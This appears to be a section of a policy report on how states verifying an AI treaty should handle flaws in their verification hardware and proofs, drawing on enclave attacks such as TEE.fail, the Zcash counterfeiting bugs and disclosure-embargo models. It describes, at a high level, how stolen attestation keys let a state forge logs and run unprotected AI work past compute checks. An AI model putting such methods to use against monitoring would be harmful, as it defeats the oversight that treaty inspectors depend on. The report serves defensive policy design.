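The RAND researchers were surprised by how rarely two parties found the same flaw. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* reports that they attribute this partly to the variety of tools and methods people used. That variety may shrink if A and B both search with AI models trained on much the same text and code. Herr and colleagues note that a widely available testing tool is likely to lead different people to the same flaws. The PHP flaws of 2026 fit this pattern, since one company found them with an AI model and another reported them independently, but one case is not enough to establish it.

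A's and B's searches may also differ. AI models' steps are partly random, so even two runs of one model may explore different parts of a program. Laboratories give their models different instructions and software, and each government may have a private model that the other has never used. A and B would also test different samples of the hardware with different instruments.

The parties could estimate how many flaws a tool contains by each sending a team to search it separately, then comparing the results through the coordinator. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. If A's team found 20 flaws and B's team found 15, of which six were the same, B would have found 30 per cent of A's flaws. This suggests a total of 20 × 15 / 6, or 50 flaws. But if the teams' models search the same parts of the tool, the overlap will be large even when many flaws remain, and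 the estimate will be too low.

A shared search would also leave mostly flaws that the common tools miss, because both teams would have reported the rest. B would be less likely to find these remaining flaws, so a state that found one with a secret method would have more reason not to disclose it. Widely available AI could therefore make hoarding pointless for most flaws but more attractive for a few.

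### Comparing secret stockpiles

A state that keeps a flaw secret would like to know whether its rival also has it, but it cannot ask without revealing the flaw. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to compare their secret stockpiles and learn only which flaws more than one of them holds. It argues that a state will more readily disclose a flaw that a rival also has, since the state can no longer rely on the flaw and its own computers are at risk.

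The system has to give the same flaw the same label when two states describe it separately. The label combines the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the vulnerable function. Public catalogues list about 2¹⁹ products and 2⁹ types of weakness, and there are about 2⁵³ plausible function names, which makes about 2⁸¹ possible labels. Each state converts its labels into fixed-length fingerprints.

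In a simple prototype, the states put fingerprints of their labels in a shared database that nobody can alter, and each looks for matches. This is unsafe because a state can guess likely labels, compute their fingerprints and compare them with its own copy of the database, and the other states would never notice. Reinhold and colleagues consider even 2⁸¹ labels too few to prevent such guessing.

Their main design uses multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. It works as follows:

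1. The states first establish the largest number of flaws that any of them holds. Each fills its own list up to that number with random dummy entries, which hides how many real ones it has.
2. For every entry, a state also supplies two random codes, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
3. The joint calculation merges the lists in order, so that identical fingerprints end up side by side, and compares neighbouring entries.
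4. For each entry it releases one of the two codes, and it shuffles the codes before everyone sees them. Only the state that supplied a code knows which flaw it belongs to.

The design protects an honest state's entries even if all the others collude and break the rules. Reinhold and colleagues rejected trusted execution environments for the calculation because states would have to trust the country that made the processors. The same concern applies to using those environments to verify an AI agreement.

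Running times are modest for a few states. The table gives estimates in minutes, based on a test calculation of similar size, not a real comparison of flaws.

| Flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The system's main limit is that it checks the calculation but not the honesty of the entries. A state can leave out a flaw it wants to hide, so the system cannot detect a breach of a duty to report. Two states may also miss a match if they label the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept this risk because they think false matches would quickly drive states away. When several states take part, a state does not learn which others share its flaw, but if only A and B take part, A learns from each match that B has the flaw too.

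The comparison could even encourage hoarding. If A learned early that B had the same flaw, A could report it and limit the damage. If that reduced *L* from 100 to 40, *H* would rise from about −19 to about 20 at a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent. A would be more willing to report the flaws B also had, but would feel safer keeping the rest. The system is therefore better suited to a regime that lets each state decide whether to disclose than to one with a binding duty, under which every genuine entry past its deadline would already be a breach.

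### A short list of tools

A treaty's list of verification tools would make matching easier, because both states would know which products were in question and could agree in advance on a name for every component and type of weakness. They would need new labels for hardware, since a laser attack on a chip's key storage has no vulnerable function to name. Reinhold and colleagues say their system can use any labelling scheme that is concise, structured and unambiguous.

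The same short list makes the labels easier to guess. Suppose the treaty covers 40 components, each with 5,000 functions, and there are still about 500 types of weakness. That gives 100 million possible labels. An ordinary computer could compute all their fingerprints in minutes, so the shared database would not keep any label secret.

With multi-party computation, a state must still enter each guess in its own list. If B already suspected one component and five types of weakness, 25,000 guesses would cover every function, and the calculation would take about three hours for two states. But A would see the agreed list length jump to 25,000, and B could not remove the entries because they are permanent. The parties could also limit each state to 100 entries, which is probably more flaws than either knows of in so few tools. B could still test a few well-informed guesses within that limit,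 and each match would tell B that A knows of the flaw and where it is.

### Catching a state that keeps quiet

No calculation can reveal a flaw that a state doesn't disclose, so detection depends on the people who know about it and on how the state behaves. In the model, if each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the flaw in any year, 20 people give a *d* of 0.02, as in the worked example. With 100 people, *d* is about 0.095, and the state no longer gains by hoarding the flaw, even at RAND's low rediscovery rate. Governments can respond by telling fewer people, and AI makes that easier, because a handful of officials may be enough if an AI system finds the flaw and writes the exploit. AI may therefore both raise *λ* and lower *d*.

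Defectors have exposed much larger breaches, though slowly. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and described a huge germ-weapons programme, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned it, came into force. Thousands of people worked in that programme, but the key-extraction method might fit on a few pages. A defector can also be mistaken or lying, so B would need documents or a demonstration.

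The age of a leaked file can show how long a state has known about a flaw, which B would have to prove under a reporting deadline. Gianpaolo Russo notes, for example, that the first tools the Shadow Brokers released appeared to date from about 2013. But a leak also gives the method to everyone else, and B may be unable to show that the file is genuine.

Past cases give only a rough idea of the chance of exposure. Crypto AG's secret ownership stayed hidden from the public for 50 years, which would correspond to a *d* of 0.02. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue after a little over five years, which would correspond to almost 0.2. At 0.2, the expected penalty alone would cancel the whole yearly benefit in the worked example. But both of these secrets came out, and including secrets that never do would lower the average.

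B could also look for signs in A's behaviour that A knew of a flaw. If A knew that trusted execution environments leaked, it would probably stop putting its own secrets in them while still inviting B to do so. Moore and colleagues considered whether a state could quietly repair its own systems and leave its rival's vulnerable, and thought that this would arouse suspicion. A tribunal could draw inferences from such conduct, as the judges did in the Corfu Channel case, but A might have stopped using trusted execution environments to save money.

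A more active test would use decoys. Airport screening software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether the guards notice. With both states' consent, a treaty secretariat could put a few harmless flaws into the tools and wait for reports. If A's laboratories had an even chance of finding each of five decoys, there would be only a 3 per cent chance that they found none, so a state that reported none would deserve closer inspection. More usefully, a state hiding flaws could not tell a decoy from a genuine flaw, so it would risk being caught each time it kept one back.

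Decoys cannot prove a breach, because A could say it had not been looking, and a duty to report would probably allow that. The secretariat would also have to keep the list of decoys secret and make sure none could be turned into a real attack. An honest state that found a decoy and saw that it was deliberate might accuse its rival of sabotage before the secretariat could explain.

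## How long to keep a flaw confidential when repair is slow

Once A has reported the key-extraction flaw to a coordinator, someone must decide how long to keep it confidential. Announcing it early warns everyone who relies on the chips, but also helps anyone who wants to cheat. Waiting for the repair avoids helping cheaters, but new chips may take years, and inspectors would meanwhile accept logs that a few officials knew to be unreliable. Software companies and researchers usually set a disclosure deadline of about three months, but the reasoning behind it applies only partly to verification hardware.

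### Why software flaws have deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the problem as a game between a coordinator, who sets the length of the embargo, and a software maker, who then decides when to release a repair. Working faster costs the maker money, while its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks, so the maker tends to release the repair later than would be best for everyone. The prospect of publication pushes it to finish sooner. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to build a repair but is short enough to discourage delay.

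A simplified example with invented numbers shows why neither immediate publication nor indefinite secrecy works. Suppose that finishing a repair in *τ* days costs the maker 8,100/*τ*. While the flaw is open, customers lose 1 a day if it is secret, because attackers sometimes find it anyway, and 9 a day if it is public. Complaints and lost sales cost the maker a quarter of what its customers lose, and it chooses the *τ* that minimizes its own total cost.

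| Policy | Day the repair arrives | Cost of the repair | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 60 | 135 | 540 | 675 |
| Publish after 90 days | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Publish only after the repair | 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |

Without a deadline, the maker takes 180 days to repair the flaw. With a 90-day deadline, it finishes on day 90, because each day after that would cost it nine times as much in customers' losses. Immediate publication leads to the fastest repair but the worst result, because customers spend 60 days exposed to a publicly known flaw.

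The model does not give a specific number of days. CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days by default. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, as the industry norm.

Hardware flaws have sometimes been kept confidential for longer than software flaws. Researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws, in June 2017, and the companies involved planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The flaws became public six days early, after outsiders noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system.

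A deadline helps only if the maker can work faster. Suppose that replacing a chip takes 730 days however hard the maker tries. With a 90-day deadline, customers lose 1 a day for 90 days and 9 a day for the remaining 640, or 5,850 in total, compared with 730 if nobody publishes. This assumes that publication makes customers worse off. If a warning let them protect themselves and cut their losses to 0.2 a day, they would lose only 146 with immediate publication. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that for software, the coordinator should shorten the embargo if some users have a work-around. For a chip that nobody can repair soon, the length of the embargo should therefore depend mostly on whether a warning raises or lowers the daily harm.

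### What AI does to an embargo

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions that an embargo needs:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The maker can repair it before somebody else finds it.
- After the repair comes out, attackers need longer to work out the flaw from it than users need to install it.

AI agents weaken the first two conditions by making rediscovery more likely, so a coordinator can no longer assume that only the finder knows about the flaw, or that this will still be true in 90 days. The third condition is failing too. Attackers can compare a repaired program with the old version to see roughly where the flaw was, and the time they need to turn that into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Users have not sped up to match. Software companies take about 63 days on average to deal with a flaw, according to the industry figure that Landolt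 and colleagues use.

An older model suggests that the case for disclosure is also stronger when flaws are easy to search for. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) set a hacker against software makers and their users, and treated releasing an update as disclosing the flaw, since the update reveals it. Disclosure was the best policy only when the hacker could search for new flaws with little effort. Such a hacker will attack whether or not the maker discloses the flaw, so secrecy protects nobody. But users must also be able to install the update, and the owner of a defective chip has no update to install.

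Landolt and colleagues propose a different way to restore the defenders' head start, by letting them use each new AI model before attackers can. In their game, an AI company decides when to release a model, and a defender and an attacker then race over each flaw, with one attempt a week. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and release a repair, which users install over about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the repair and work backwards from it.

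If a step succeeds with chance *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The table applies that rule to the chances the researchers assigned to each AI model. It covers a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's shortcut through the repair.

| Models in use | Weeks until an attack is ready | Weeks until a repair is released |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
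| The defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

A better model speeds up both sides, but on these figures it helps the attacker more. The defender is slightly ahead when both use GPT-4o and three weeks behind when both use Mythos Preview. The defender regains the lead if the attacker uses a model one generation older than the defender's.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best policy in the full game was to give defenders the new model 24 weeks early. This reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 under a simultaneous release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. When the researchers varied their estimates at random, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of trials. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first,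 and Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the 168 days. The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances of success from test results. The researchers also had no public data on what a delayed release costs an AI company, so the best window depends on the cost they chose.

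The bigger difficulty for a treaty is that the game requires the defender and the attacker to be different parties, while A and B would each be both. If A's laboratories got a new model 24 weeks early, they could use it to find flaws in the chips and not report them. The only recipients who fit the defender's role are a coordinator's own laboratories or a jointly hired red team, which could search the tools for flaws before either government had the model. Even then, the repair would lag. In the game, which covers 48 weeks, a repair reaches all users in nine weeks, but replacing 20,000 chips would take two years, more than twice the length of the game.

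### Three attacks that nobody repaired

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each attack requires physical access to the machine. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | Cost of the equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Mainly the integrity of data in SGX and SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory |
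| WireTap | About $1,000 | Mainly the secrecy of data in SGX, also on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of keys in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer DDR5 servers, including Intel's attestation keys |

The attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* comes closest to the flaw that A has found. With a stolen attestation key, they could sign a false report about what a machine was running. They also ran AI work with no protection while passing the check that Nvidia provides for its AI chips. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues think a hobbyist could assemble theirs from second-hand parts.

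The researchers followed the usual practice of telling vendors before publishing. The Battering RAM team told Intel and AMD in February 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and both companies issued advisories on 30 September, the day the research came out. The TEE.fail researchers told Intel in April, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. They published on 28 October. CyberInsider reports that they also warned the operators of the services they had broken into.

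Intel therefore had about seven months' notice of Battering RAM and at least six of TEE.fail, and neither embargo produced a repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's position on WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel's reason in the WireTap case was that its security assumptions do not cover an attacker with physical access to the machine. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

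The companies' position is consistent, since they designed server processors for data centres whose operators guard the building, and protection against remote attackers remains useful there. But many customers buy these processors so that they need not trust the operator, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such environments are supposed to resist exactly this kind of physical access. By analogy, he is plainly right about a verification agreement, because the inspected state operates the data centre. The maker could dismiss A's report as out of scope, and the 90-day deadline would then put pressure on a company that has no intention of acting. The parties would have to make the purchase contract for the chips cover physical attacks and require the maker to replace vulnerable chips.

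AMD learned of TEE.fail about four months after Intel did. If A and B used chips from different companies, simultaneous notice would have to include both companies.

The problem also continued after publication. The Battering RAM researchers had expected that a more advanced device could work on DDR5 servers, and 28 days later TEE.fail showed that one could. In September 2026 The Hacker News reported another attack, DDRop, on TDX and SEV-SNP.

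### Whether to go on using a broken tool

A verifier that checks an attested chip relies partly on the maker, whose servers report whether the machine's security is up to date. "Up to date" means that the machine has every repair the maker has issued. Intel had issued no repair for the weakness that the TEE.fail team used, and the machines from which the team extracted keys had the best status Intel gives.

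Vulnerable machines can keep their trusted status even after a repair exists. After researchers disclosed an earlier group of SGX flaws in 2022, vulnerable machines stayed trusted for months, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A maker has a reason to wait, because withdrawing the status cuts off every customer who has not yet installed the repair. Treaty inspectors could not leave that decision to a company, especially one based in A or B, so the coordinator would need its own list of machines whose signatures count.

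Some services that had relied on these processors responded to TEE.fail by checking where machines were. They now accept signatures only from processors in known, secure data centres, or only from a list of individual processors. A and B could easily draw up such a list because they have already declared their chips, but it would achieve much less for them. A bank that rents a chip from A is reassured to know that it is in A's data centre, but the people with access to it there are the ones B fears might tamper with it.

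How useful the logs remain depends on how likely they are to expose cheating. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is cheating and then receives a clean monthly account. If the logs would expose cheating 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about half a per cent. If A can forge any log, B learns nothing from a clean account, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. If inspectors seal the server racks and would catch half of all tampering, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. So once the flaw is known, the logs are still useful to B only if inspectors can guard the machines.

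They would have little time to notice an intruder. The coverage that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At eight chips per server, A's 4,000 diverted chips would occupy 500 servers, and attacking them one after another would take 25 hours, plus the time to open the machines. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers worked on the Battering RAM attack, says it leaves no trace.

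B therefore needs to know in advance what will replace a failed tool. For each tool, the parties could agree on substitute checks, the staff and equipment those checks need, and how many months they will accept the substitutes before limits on AI work lapse or chips have to be switched off. Otherwise they would have to negotiate these terms after a flaw was found, and any state that benefited from delay would stall the talks.

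### Counterfeit coins that nobody could see

Cryptographic proofs can fail in the same invisible way, and the closest case comes from Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose users can hide the amounts they pay. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the network, without revealing the amount, that the payer has not created money from nothing. A proof about AI training would do a similar job, so a flaw that makes the system accept false proofs is a false-pass flaw in both settings.

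On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in the research paper on which Zcash's proofs rested. The error would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that four people at the company kept the secret. They hid the repair inside an already planned upgrade, which took effect on 28 October. The company also withdrew a large file that an attacker would have needed and falsely said that somebody had deleted it by accident. Staff later rebuilt the file from DVDs held by participants in the system's original set-up (Sophos, 2019) and posted it once the upgrade was running.

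Other currencies had copied the flawed system. On 13 November the company warned two of them, Komodo and Horizen, and set a 90-day deadline for going public. Horizen finished its repair by 18 January. The company announced the flaw publicly on 5 February 2019, eleven months after the discovery. Smaller projects learned of it only then, and at least one, Bitcoin Private, apparently still had the flaw that day. Bitcoin Private was a rival with a murky history, and a Zcash researcher told Hackett there was "no way for us to responsibly disclose" the flaw to its team. Bitcoin Private's coins were worth $18 million in total, compared with $22 million for Horizen's.

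The company could not rule out that somebody had already made counterfeit coins, and it acknowledged in its announcement, *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, that nobody would have detected them. It doubted that this had happened because very few people understood the mathematics well enough and it had seen no unusually large transfers. These reasons are reasonable, but outsiders must trust the company's judgement to accept them. MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company’s covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* (2019) found it more shocking that a handful of employees had kept the secret for eight months than that the flaw existed, though it thought the secrecy would have caused less fuss at an ordinary software company.

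A treaty coordinator would struggle to copy this timetable. Zcash's own engineers controlled the repair, and users installed the upgrade without knowing what was in it. A and B would each examine, line by line, any change to the equipment that monitors them, and B's engineers would ask why one part had changed. With current AI tools, they might have the answer the same day. A cover story like the one about the deleted file would be worse, because if the truth came out, B would take the story for an attempt to hide cheating. The Zcash team also chose not to warn a rival it distrusted, but under the treaty the equivalent of that rival is the only other party.

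In 2026 the same currency had a second flaw of this kind, in a newer part of its system called Orchard. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Taylor Hornby, whom the developers had hired to look for flaws, found it on 29 May using Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. He told the engineers at once, they completed the repair by 2 June, and the account appeared on 4 June. In 2018 the repair alone had taken almost eight months.

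The Orchard flaw had been open since May 2022, and Wilcox and colleagues say there is no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone used it. They propose to settle the question by moving everyone's coins to a new pool and counting them as they move. Since the system records how many coins went into the old pool, it can refuse to let more come out. A commenter on the project's forum pointed out that a counterfeiter who moved first would get the fake coins through, and honest owners would be unable to move all of theirs.

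Verification can use a similar count. If a proof system for AI training failed, A's past proofs would be worthless, but the total number of chips and the electricity they drew would still limit how much hidden work A could have done. Inspectors have to record those totals from the first day, using a method that does not depend on the proofs.

### Three timetables for A's flaw

Suppose that a laboratory needs physical access to exploit the key-extraction flaw, that the maker must design a new chip, and that A and B will need two years to replace all 20,000. A coordinator could choose among three timetables.

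| Timetable | Who knows what on the first day | Main danger for A and B | Flaw it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice at once | Both states and the maker get the method | Either state can forge logs until the last chip is replaced | Leak flaw |
| Early warning, details later | Both states learn the effect, while the laboratories and the maker get the method | Each state's own laboratories start looking for the method | False-alarm flaw |
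| Notice after repair | Only the coordinator, its laboratories and the maker know | B keeps to the limits for two years on evidence that the coordinator knows is bad | False-pass flaw with a quick repair |

Full notice suits a flaw that leaks secrets because users can protect themselves at once. Once B stops loading its model into the environment, A has nothing left to steal there. A detailed description then helps B more than it hurts, because B can use it to work out what A might already have taken. The notice should go only to the parties, because banks and cloud companies may have secrets in the same chips and need time to move them.

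With a false-alarm flaw, a government might act on forged evidence at any time, so both sides must learn quickly that the evidence is in doubt. The forgery method can be disclosed later, because a state that really had cheated could use it to forge a few alarms against itself, let the laboratories expose them, and so discredit the genuine alarm. Project Zero has used a similar timetable for ordinary software since July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline falls, but gives no technical details.

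Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired makes most sense for a false-pass flaw, where a warning mainly helps the state that wants to cheat, but it works only if the repair is quick. If B has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding the flaw itself, and 200 people at the maker, the laboratories and the coordinator know about it, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of leaking it, then the chance that the flaw has been found or leaked is about 10 per cent after 90 days and about 57 per cent after two years. On those terms, a software error in the program that checks signatures could stay confidential for 90 days, with extra reruns of declared work in the meantime, but a defect in silicon would take too long to repair to be kept secret until then.

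The key-extraction flaw belongs to all three types. Its leak rules out waiting two years to say anything, and full notice would give both states a working forgery method. The coordinator would therefore warn both governments on the first day but withhold the method until the replacement is complete or somebody else finds it.

Withholding the forgery method may gain less time than the two years suggest, because even a vague warning gives B's laboratories a clue. The parties should assume that B will have the method within months, and have reruns and seals in place when the warning goes out. If inspectors can arrange those checks in a week, a week's silence is worth the risk when the flaw produces false passes, but not when it leaks information.

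Someone must also have the power to end an embargo this long. If the maker is in B and replacement is slow, B's government could ask for repeated extensions while its laboratories worked out how to exploit the flaw. The coordinator could renew the embargo for 90 days at a time, and only on evidence of progress, such as a count of chips replaced. The embargo should end early, without a vote, if an outside researcher reports the same flaw or inspectors find a forged log, because secrecy then mainly protects anyone exploiting the flaw.
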